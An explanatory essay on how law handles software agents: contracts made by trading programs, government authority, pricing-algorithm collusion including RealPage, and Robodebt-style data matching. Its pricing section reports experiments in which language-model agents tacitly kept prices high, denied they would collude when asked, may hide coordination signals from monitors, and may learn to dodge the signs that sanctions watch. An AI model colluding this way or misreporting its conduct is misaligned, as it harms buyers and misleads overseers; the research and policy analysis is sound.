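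A language model may also write in its working notes that a price is an obvious error and that it should accept quickly. A person who thought this would lose the contract. The majority's test depends on what people knew, so it is not obvious how a court applying it would treat the note. Under Mance's approach, a court would ask how a reasonable trader would have seen the deal, so it would not need to decide whether software can know anything. His approach therefore seems to suit language-model agents better, although he too was writing about deterministic programs.

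### Statutes that make these contracts valid

Legislatures had dealt with the simpler question of whether contracts made by software are valid long before *Quoine*. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999, is law in every American state except New York, which has its own legislation. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters assumed that such programs would follow preset instructions, but noted in their official commentary that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. A federal statute of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

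Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so it would not have decided *Quoine*. The Model Law on Automated Contracting goes further. It covers deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and under article 5 a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws for states to adopt, approved the model law in July 2024.

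Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's action. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone is no defence. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. A buyer who rents an agent from a software company is therefore normally answerable to the seller for what the agent does, and has to pursue any complaint against the software company separately.

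Article 8, on unexpected actions, is optional. It stops a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if two conditions hold:

- the other side could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the party relying on it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other side did not expect it.

In the earlier example, the buyer's agent missed that its limit had been cut to 10,000 dollars. Under article 7, the deal still counts as the buyer's. Article 8 would probably not help the buyer, because the seller had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

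It is less clear how *Quoine* would have been decided under article 8. The forced purchases at 10 bitcoin probably meet the first condition. The second depends on whether a court should treat B2C2 as a firm whose staff were asleep or as one that was looking at its screen, and the Singapore judges split on that point. Any agreement between the parties also overrides the article, and a clause making filled orders irreversible might count as one. The drafters considered a general rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but UNCITRAL reports that they left the matter to judges because legal systems and circumstances vary so much.

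A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote, recommends that all states consider the model law when they write or revise e-commerce legislation. Wide adoption has a good precedent, since more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024). The Commonwealth published its own model law on digital trade in 2025, partly to help members adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws, including this one (Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*). Some reformers see less need for new legislation. The Law Commission of England and Wales advised in 2021 that existing law could accommodate contracts performed by computer code.

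### When the principal is a government

Between private parties, an agent's actions can bind the principal in two ways. *Actual authority* is permission the principal gave. *Apparent authority* arises when the principal's own conduct leads the counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Courts developed these ideas for human agents, but apparent authority protects a seller much as article 7 does. A firm that sends an agent to negotiate usually cannot escape a deal by later revealing a private limit on the agent's authority.

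The United States government can usually avoid being bound by a promise its representative had no authority to make. In the spring of 1945, farmers in Idaho applied for wheat insurance from the government's Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. They told the local committee acting for the corporation that 400 of their 460 acres were reseeded winter wheat land. The committee replied that the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted the application, which did not mention the reseeding. In July a drought destroyed most of the crop. The corporation refused to pay for the reseeded land because its regulations excluded it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court ruled for the corporation by five votes to four. The majority held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority, even if the representative doesn't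 know it.

The corporation had published the regulation in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the *Register*. Under a similar rule for purchasing, only contracting officers may sign contracts for the federal government, and each can bind it only within the authority delegated to them.

These rules protect public money, which only the legislature may commit. If officials could bind the Treasury simply by appearing to have authority, a careless or corrupt one could spend funds Congress never approved. The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning again in 1990, when it denied disability benefits to a retired Navy employee who had lost his entitlement by following an official's wrong advice.

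Whoever relied on the government bears the cost. Suppose the buyer with the 10,000-dollar limit is a federal agency, and its purchasing agent orders servers for 15,000. A supplier could probably insist on payment from a private firm, but may have no contract at all with the agency. A senior official can ratify the purchase later, and courts have sometimes made agencies pay the value of goods they kept. This gives the agency something close to an option, since it can ratify the unauthorised deals that turn out well and disown the others. The supplier is also worse placed than the Idaho farmers, who could in theory have looked up the regulation, because an agent's spending limit may exist only in the agency's access-management system. Giving counterparties a technical way to check an agent's authority could reduce this problem.

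An Australian case reached a similar result by different reasoning. In December 2014 the tax office sent a Mr Pintarich a letter offering to accept about $839,000 by the end of January as payment of his debt, including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The office later told him that most of the interest was still due. An official had entered information into a system that generated the letter from a template, and had not read the letter before it went out. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward sign of it. Nobody had decided to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

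Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He noted that agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and argued that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to this. His concern is stronger for AI agents than it was for a letter template. If an agent handles a case from start to finish, there may be no mental process at all, and the agency could disown a favourable letter whenever it proved expensive. A citizen who received an unfavourable letter might also struggle to challenge it under a statute that provides for review of "decisions". Parliament can prevent this by statute, but only for the powers the statute covers. Under Australian social security law, for instance, a decision by an approved computer program counts as a decision of the department's head.

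Private firms are less able to deny responsibility for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Undoing what both systems have done

Whether an agreement is valid and whether anyone can reverse its effects are separate questions. In *Quoine* the trades were valid, but Quoine had already reversed them, because it controlled both accounts. The trial judge refused to order it to return the bitcoin because the price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 was therefore limited to damages. In *Merrill* the farmers had no valid insurance for the reseeded land, and they found out too late to buy any elsewhere.

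Even Quoine's reversal was incomplete, because in the hours before it B2C2's software had used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin. Mance's remedy was available only if nobody else had acquired rights that a court would need to protect, and fast software makes that condition harder to meet.

A cooling-off period helps only if neither side acts on the contract until it ends. In *Quoine*, one day would have been enough for staff to notice the error, but B2C2's software would have had to leave the bitcoin untouched. If the ministry can cancel for three days but its supplier is immediately bound to a component maker, cancelling moves the loss to the supplier. When prices change quickly, the party with the right to cancel can also wait to see which way they move before deciding. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases but exempts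 goods and services whose price depends on financial markets, presumably for this reason.

In EU public procurement, an authority awarding a larger contract must announce the winner and then wait at least 10 days before it signs. The pause lets a losing bidder challenge the award before there is a contract to undo. But member states may waive this pause for orders placed under an existing framework agreement, which is where purchasing agents would be easiest to use.

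Human sign-off also happens before the contract binds. Requiring it for every agreement would lose most of the speed that agents offer and could produce the piles of approval requests that Kaptein and colleagues warn about. A narrower rule could send a person only unusual agreements, such as those priced more than 20 percent away from a reference price. That rule would have caught the trades in *Quoine*, but it would not catch a disagreement about the meaning of "deadline".

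In government, a signature can catch errors and also supply the authority or the decision that the software lacks. The signer must have the authority to make the commitment and must have read the document. The committee in *Merrill* was made up of people but still could not bind the corporation, and the official in *Pintarich* helped produce the letter but never read it. A supplier whose sales agent has reached terms with a federal purchasing agent would be wise to get written confirmation from a named contracting officer before shipping anything.

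## Pricing software: coordination without an agreement

Courts will hold firms to a contract that their programs made without anyone knowing. In competition law, the problem is that programs can have the effect of an agreement without making one. Suppose two suppliers each let a program set the price of server hardware, and each program learns that when it cuts its price, the other soon follows. Both programs therefore keep their prices high and the ministry pays more, although the suppliers never spoke and their programs exchanged no messages.

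This is tacit collusion. Cartel law mostly covers explicit collusion, which the parties or their agents arrange by communicating. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and the European Union's rule covers agreements and "concerted practices". A firm that merely follows its rival's prices normally breaks neither rule. Tacit collusion is also harder to prohibit, because a court can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices across the road in the way it can order competitors to stop meeting.

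### When high prices can last

Game theory gives a condition under which sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. In the model, two sellers set prices at the same moment in each period, with no fixed last period. Each earns $C$ per period if both keep prices high and $N$ if both compete. A seller that undercuts while the other's price is still high earns $D$ in that period, after which both compete forever. The discount factor $\delta$ is what one unit of profit in the next period is worth now.

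Keeping the price high is worth $C/(1-\delta)$ in total, and undercutting is worth $D + \delta N/(1-\delta)$. Coordination holds if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

$$\delta \ge \frac{D - C}{D - N}$$

With $D = 98$, $C = 50$ and $N = 47.5$, the threshold is $48/50.5$, or about 0.95. It is high because a seller that undercuts gains 48 at once and loses only 2.5 in each later period.

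Suppose profit a year from now is worth 0.90 of profit today. If the sellers change prices once a year, the later losses are worth only 22.5 today, so undercutting is profitable and coordination fails. If they change prices monthly, the factor per period is the twelfth root of 0.90, about 0.991, and coordination holds. All the profit figures shrink to a twelfth, which leaves the threshold unchanged. Faster repricing helps coordination because a seller that undercuts has less time to profit before the other responds. With these numbers, coordination requires at least three price changes a year, though two is only just too few.

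The condition shows only that high prices can last. Constant competition is also stable, so sellers need some way to move from competing to keeping prices high. Human sellers often do this by talking, which leaves evidence. The condition also assumes that each seller can see the other's price and tell when the other is undercutting it.

### Evidence from simulations and petrol stations

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. They used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each possible price by trial and error. Two such programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period. On average, they earned about 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make compared with competing firms. When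 the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then raised their prices again over several periods. This retaliation is the most important result because it would not be expected from programs that had simply failed to learn to compete.

But learning took about 850,000 periods on average, or over 2,300 years at one price change a day. A firm could first train its program in a simulated market, although what the program learned would depend on how well the simulated rival matched the real one. Abada and Lambin (2023) also argue that some apparent collusion comes from programs that stop exploring too early.

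The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations. They must report price changes to a public database, but no register shows which stations use pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to nearby rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed at about the same time. Because stations might also adopt software for reasons connected with their margins, they used adoption by other stations of the same brand to isolate the software's effect.

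In the 2020 version of the paper, margins rose by about 9 percent on average at stations that adopted pricing software, but didn't rise at those without a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28 percent if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did. The version published in 2024 reports the same pattern and extends it to places with three stations. If the software were just better at predicting demand, lone stations should have gained too, so weaker competition is the likelier explanation. The data don't show how competition weakened. The programs may have learned to respond to each other, or rival stations may have bought software from the same vendor.

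### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the training problem because they can set prices in a market they have never seen. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent built on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, an agent received up to 100 periods of data on both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, wrote plans for its next turn, and set a price. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

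The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to combined profits close to a monopolist's. A merchant could easily write either set without thinking about competitors.

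To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much, so the written plans had at least some influence on prices.

The agents did retaliate, but only mildly. For each dollar that a rival cut, an agent with the first text cut its own price by about 10 cents in the next period, and eventually by about 20 cents if the rival's cut lasted. That doesn't look like enough to deter undercutting. By a rough calculation from the paper's demand model, a firm that permanently cut its price by 14 percent from the monopoly level would earn about 16 percent more, assuming the average response holds for a cut this large. Some agents priced above the monopoly level, where a real cartel would gain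 by charging less. So the high prices seem to come more from a general tendency to avoid price wars than from punishment that made undercutting unprofitable. Customers pay the same either way, but a regulator that looks for the punishments described in the theory may not find them.

A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and with firms that use different pricing agents. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the market they study leaves out many real complications and covers a single time horizon. They also point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude explicitly. Agents may also coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary-looking behaviour, so reading their messages is not a complete safeguard.

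### RealPage, a shared adviser

The main American case about pricing software involves something closer to a traditional cartel. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. Landlords gave RealPage nonpublic data, such as signed rents and vacancies, and the software used data from competing properties in its recommendations. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and several large landlords the following January. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them more than 25 percent within 11 months. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

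No trial tested these claims, because RealPage and the department settled in November 2025. A federal judge had approved the deal by 19 May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Newsday). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out four main restrictions:

- **Calculating rents.** The software may not use nonpublic data from other owners' properties. A building with too little history, whose owner has no comparable property, may borrow data from outside its metropolitan area until it has two years of its own.
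- **Training.** RealPage may train models on other owners' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Rent data may train only a model that predicts whether tenants will renew after an offer. No model may identify geographic effects more finely than by state.
- **Features.** If the software limits daily changes in its recommendations, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting one.
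- **Monitoring.** A monitor whom the department selects and RealPage pays will serve for three years, with access to the code and to documents on how the models are trained.

Critics doubt that these limits go far enough. The American Antitrust Institute asked how limits on data would stop RealPage from recommending above-market rents (*AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, 2026). It noted the department's own allegation that recommendations raise market prices even when landlords reject them. One critic told Bisnow that the deal was "a green light for a lot of collaboration through an intermediary". RealPage had said that most of the data behind its daily recommendations already complied. If so, the settlement may change less than its length suggests. The government replied that the deal fully resolves the problem (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*,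 2026).

The monitor can see both the data and the program, which no single landlord or tenant could. But the monitor's reports go to the executive branch, which may disclose them only in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. The settlement therefore provides much stronger institutional oversight than democratic oversight, and a tenant who wants to know whether RealPage is complying has to trust the Justice Department.

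Tenants have had more success in their own suit. On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 property companies, which deny wrongdoing. The settlements do not cover RealPage, and the case against it continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, described the lawsuit as settled. New Jersey is also suing. Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, reported that the state's claims survived because it alleges that all but one of the landlords largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage. That allegation makes cartel law easier to apply, because landlords who hand the same decision to the same adviser look much more like parties to an agreement than two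 rivals with separate programs do.

### What the laws of 2025 reach

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence prices or terms (Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability*). The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or while coercing someone into adopting its recommendations. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may not prohibit much that was previously legal, because it still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

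Its procedural change may matter more. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a complaint now has to make an agreement plausible but does not have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This makes it easier for plaintiffs to reach the stage where they can demand internal documents, though they must still prove their case.

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rental housing, but it goes further. It applies to software with a "coordinating function", which collects information such as rents from several owners or managers, analyses it and recommends terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations is treated as having made an unlawful agreement, even if nobody proves that the landlords agreed.

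RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing this provision against landlords. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects. Her main objection was that the law doesn't distinguish between public and nonpublic data, so a landlord could break it by hiring a consultant to analyse advertised rents (Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026)). She called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). Private plaintiffs can still sue under the provision, and a separate ban on facilitating agreements between landlords remains in force. In October the attorney general asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request.

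A shared adviser that pools private data gives competitors information they could not get by themselves. Separate programs that watch public prices only use what anyone can see, although they do so faster and more persistently than people. The rules treat these arrangements very differently:

| Rule | Shared adviser with private data | Shared adviser with public data only | Separate programs that watch public prices |
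| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealPage settlement | Restricts it, for RealPage only | Allows it | Does not apply |
| California, AB 325 | Illegal with an agreement or coercion | Illegal with an agreement or coercion | Generally does not apply |
| New York, rule for landlords | Prohibits it, but the state cannot currently enforce the rule | Same, and this breadth led to the injunction | Does not apply |

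California's law may apply when two sellers rent the same language model and each lets it respond to the other's prices, since both are arguably using a common pricing algorithm. According to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law doesn't cover firms' own proprietary tools, but a rented model isn't obviously proprietary. Plaintiffs would still have to show an agreement or coercion, and the GPT-4 experiment involved neither.

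### Remedies for prices that nobody agreed on

Limits on shared data are fairly easy to write and check, but they can't help when the only information that passes between competitors is their public prices. In that case, an authority has to look at the whole market, the pricing programs, or the incentives.

Monitoring prices across a market can reveal a pattern that no individual seller's records show. A regulator with data like Germany's could look for places where margins rose after every seller adopted software. It would need data on costs too, because a rise in wholesale prices pushes up all the stations' prices together. Public price data help drivers find cheap petrol, but they also let each station's software detect a rival's price cut within minutes.

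Convincing evidence of high margins doesn't prove a cartel, but some authorities can act without that proof. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can impose remedies after a market investigation without showing that any firm broke the law, and Germany's competition authority gained a similar power in 2023. These powers suit tacit collusion better than cartel law does, but an investigation takes far longer than a pricing program needs to adapt. Limiting how often sellers may change their prices would weaken coordination directly, but in the example above the limit would have to be two changes a year, which is too few for any petrol station.

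Auditing the program looks workable on paper for RealPage, whose monitor can read the code. Reading a language-model agent's code would reveal much less, and the agent's instructions may look harmless. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the model's answer was no. An auditor would have to put the agent in a simulated market, cut the rival's price and measure the response. A firm can do this against a copy of its own agent, but only an authority could make two competitors submit their agents to a joint test.

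Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested enforced sanctions in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. Pairs of language-model firms sold several goods and could collude by dividing the goods between them. The researchers compared three regimes across six pairings of models, half of which combined different models, with 90 runs for each regime:

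1. In the *ungoverned* regime, the firms faced only the incentives of the market.
2. In the *constitutional* regime, their instructions also contained a written prohibition on collusion.
3. In the *institutional* regime, a public set of rules specified penalties and ways to return to good standing. One program turned market results into cases, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log.

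Severe collusion occurred in half of the ungoverned runs and in 5 of the 90 institutional runs (5.6 percent). The average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. This seems at odds with the GPT-4 experiment, where changing a few words changed prices considerably. Perhaps those words suggested a profitable competitive move, whereas a prohibition only rules out conduct that an agent may not recognize as collusion.

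The result is encouraging, but the enforcing programs had the advantage of seeing the whole market and being able to apply penalties automatically. The experiment measured collusion by specialisation and concentration. If the penalties responded to the same signs, some of the improvement may reflect agents that learned to avoid those signs without colluding less. Outside a simulation, a firm may specialise in a product because it can make that product more cheaply, and under cartel law an authority can't fine it for the pattern alone. A marketplace could include such penalties in its terms, as exchanges do in their trading rules, but it would then need an appeal procedure for sellers with an innocent explanation.

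### Bidding agents and the government buyer

Governments usually buy through tenders, in which suppliers submit sealed bids and the lowest acceptable one often wins. Fish and colleagues found similar results in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A tender is roughly the reverse, so agents bidding for a ministry's contract may well keep their bids too high.

Coordination also depends on how often the bidders meet. If a ministry buys servers once a year, a supplier that undercuts its rivals keeps the whole gain for a year, and with the earlier numbers coordination would fail. But the same suppliers may compete for orders from dozens of agencies, and their agents can answer a low bid at one agency with a low bid at the next. Frequent small orders under a framework agreement also make it easier to retaliate. Publishing the results lets citizens and losing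 bidders check an award, but it also shows every bidding agent who undercut whom. An authority could delay publishing the losing bids while still disclosing the winner and the price.

Competition authorities already screen tenders for signs of bid rigging, which is explicit collusion. A cartel often chooses the winner in advance and has the others bid slightly more, so the bids are unusually close together. A common screen divides the standard deviation of the bids by their average. For bids of 90, 100 and 110 the result is 10 percent, and for bids of 98, 100 and 102 it is 2 percent, which would justify a closer look. South Korea's competition authority has run an automated screening system on public tenders since 2006.

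These screens may work less well on AI agents. Agents that collude tacitly don't need sham bids, so their bids may not be close together. Honest suppliers that use the same language model and the same component prices may submit nearly identical bids, which would raise false alarms. Investigators normally follow up a flagged tender by looking for emails and evidence of meetings, which tacit collusion doesn't leave behind.

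A ministry is still better placed than a tenant because it can respond without proving coordination. If all the bids are well above its own cost estimate, it can usually cancel the tender, invite more suppliers, or combine several small orders into one large one. Combining orders makes undercutting more tempting and retaliation slower. The ministry has to give reasons for a cancellation, and a documented cost estimate would probably survive a challenge, while a claim that the bids looked coordinated might not.

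Bidders for American federal contracts have long had to certify that they set their prices independently, without consulting or agreeing with a competitor. A supplier whose agent had learned to keep its bids high could truthfully sign that certification. It would be more useful to require each bidder to name its pricing software and whose data the software uses, since the ministry would then at least know if three of its four bidders used the same software.

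## Data matching between agencies: the US Act of 1988 and Australia's Robodebt

When two government agencies compare their records about a person on benefits, she is not a party to the exchange and may not know that it happened. She therefore can't call it off and go elsewhere, as a ministry can cancel a tender and look for other suppliers if it suspects its bidders. Agencies were cutting people's payments because of such comparisons decades before AI agents existed.

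### How a match becomes a decision

*Computer matching* means comparing two sets of records by computer, usually to find people who are receiving money they are not entitled to. For example, if a benefit stops while the recipient is in prison, an agency can compare its payment records with prison records to find prisoners who are still being paid.

1. The prison authority (the *source agency*) sends the benefits agency (the *recipient agency*) a file with each inmate's name, date of birth, Social Security number and date of admission.
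2. The benefits agency's computer looks for the same numbers among the people it pays. Each number that appears in both files is a "hit".
3. A caseworker checks the hit. The number may contain a typing error, or the inmate may have left prison last month.
4. The agency writes to the recipient, waits for a reply, and then stops the payment or drops the case.

Only the fourth step harms anyone, and the third is the most expensive. *Computer Matching Act* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives examples of both the benefits and the errors of matching. According to the chairman of a House committee, matching helped the Social Security Administration find more than 720,000 inmates who were improperly receiving benefits between 1997 and 2009. But when Alabama used Social Security records to check the citizenship of children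 applying for health coverage, the match wrongly flagged over 1,000 of them in its first year. They would have lost coverage if nobody had checked the results.

### The steps in the 1988 Act

Congress wanted to prevent agencies from searching government files without a defined purpose. The *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* requires two agencies to sign a written agreement before they match records. The agreement must state the purpose and legal authority of the match, every data element the agencies will compare, the approximate number of records, the start and end dates, and the expected savings. It must also explain how the agencies will verify hits and when they will destroy the records.

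Each agency's Data Integrity Board then reviews the agreement. The board consists of senior officials, including the inspector general (the agency's internal watchdog) if the agency has one. It normally cannot approve a match without an analysis showing that the benefits are likely to exceed the costs. Approval lasts up to 18 months, and the board can extend it once by up to a year if nothing about the match changes.

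The agencies send the agreement to two committees of Congress, give it to anyone who asks, and publish a notice in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before matching starts. Congress has no veto at this stage, but its members and the public have time to object.

The last two steps protect the individual. An agency may not cut or refuse a benefit because of a match until an officer or employee of the agency has independently verified the information. Where income is involved, the employee has to confirm the amount, whether the person had access to it, and during what period. The agency must then tell the person what it found and give her time to contest it. The 1988 text guaranteed at least 30 days. Congress loosened both protections in 1990. A benefit program's own deadline now applies even if it is shorter, and a board can waive independent verification for some benefit data that it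 considers highly reliable.

The Act also makes each agency partly responsible for the other's conduct. A source agency must stop sending records if it has reason to believe the recipient is skipping verification or breaking the agreement. The ministry and its supplier would have a duty like this only if they had written it into a contract.

### Exemptions and compliance

The Act covers matches that check eligibility for federal benefits, recover benefit debts, or compare federal personnel records. It exempts some tax matches and matches done for statistics, research, security clearances, or foreign counterintelligence. It also exempts criminal investigators' searches for evidence against a named person. Congress later exempted the prisoner matches described above and the health department's matches against fraud. It has amended the law ten times, most recently in 2014, according to the Congressional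 Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights*.

Auditors found early on that agencies treated the cost-benefit requirement as a formality. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) reviewed 277 agreements and found little support for their estimates. Two decades later, GAO examined 82 agreements at seven agencies. Of these, 68 had a cost-benefit analysis, but only two of the analyses covered all four of the basic costs and benefits that GAO looked for. The boards had still approved every agreement, including one whose analysis had no estimate of costs or benefits. Only the Department of Veterans Affairs could show that its board had carried out the required annual review. Officials at the Department of Labor did not know where to send their reports.

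The seven agencies also disagreed about what counts as a match. Education officials thought the Act covered a query about a single applicant, while the Department of Homeland Security thought it covered only comparisons of two complete systems of records. Homeland Security therefore had no matching agreement for its online service for checking the immigration status of benefit applicants. The Social Security Administration had none for some of its exchanges with Veterans Affairs, saying that Veterans Affairs staff looked people up directly through a terminal. GAO asked the Office of Management and Budget, which issues guidance on the Act, to settle the question. GAO reports that the office replied in 2017 that its guidance was already clear.

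So an agency could avoid the agreement, the board and the public notice by asking about people one at a time. It makes no difference to the recipient whether her name was one of a million in a file or the only one in the query.

### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Australia's welfare agency had long compared what benefit recipients reported earning with what their employers reported to the tax office. Before 2015, staff investigated about 20,000 of the discrepancies a year, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme that followed, which the public came to call Robodebt, removed most of that work. By late 2016 the Department of Human Services was sending about 20,000 notices a week. If each case had taken an official two hours, the department would have needed over 1,000 full-time staff to check them.

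Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and asked them to explain any difference. If they could not show that their original reports were right, the department demanded repayment.

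Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and receives benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings for those months. Assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
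| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | Not relevant, as she made no claim | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 per fortnight, A$5,850 in total |

Her real debt is zero. The tax office's file and the welfare agency's file are both correct, as both logs were in the dispute over the word "deadline". The error arises only when a program infers her fortnightly income from her annual income. When an employer had given exact dates of employment, the department often averaged over that period, which made the calculation less wrong, but it still failed for anyone with irregular shifts.

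To disprove the debt, she needed payslips or bank statements from as far back as 2010. An employer might have closed since then, and someone who had changed address might never see the first letter. The American Act puts the burden on the agency instead, and requires it to confirm the period in which a person had the income, a check that Robodebt left out.

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The responsible minister put the number affected at 433,000, and the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, as The New Daily (2023) reported. Some welfare recipients took their own lives.

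### Why it lasted more than four years

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the advice nor the averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official at Human Services, the department that built the system, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that ministers receive, with any proposal, all legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. It also recommended that agencies finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, since an agency can ignore a draft more easily than a final opinion.

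The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017 after heavy press criticism, and reported that April that the system was operating consistently with the law. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services had given the Ombudsman the 2014 advice together with a newer, favourable one, and had falsely explained that the older advice concerned a different proposal. The department withheld its instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this explanation was false. The anti-corruption commission later found that a senior official at the department had intentionally misled the investigation. The Ombudsman had the power to investigate but relied on the department to explain its own documents. The inquiry was probably worse than no inquiry, because it allowed the department to cite an independent body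 in its defence.

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. One of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in 2017 that an averaged figure did not prove a debt, and others reached similar conclusions. But the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that at the first level the tribunal sat in private and did not publish its decisions. When the department lost, it could cancel that person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. An appeal to the second level would have made the reasoning public, and the department did not appeal. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

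Individuals could contest their debts, and some won, but this did not change the method. A case in open court ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, a recipient with legal aid lawyers, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. The government's Solicitor-General advised that September that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and in November the government conceded her case. It had avoided a ruling in an earlier case by recalculating the debt as zero.

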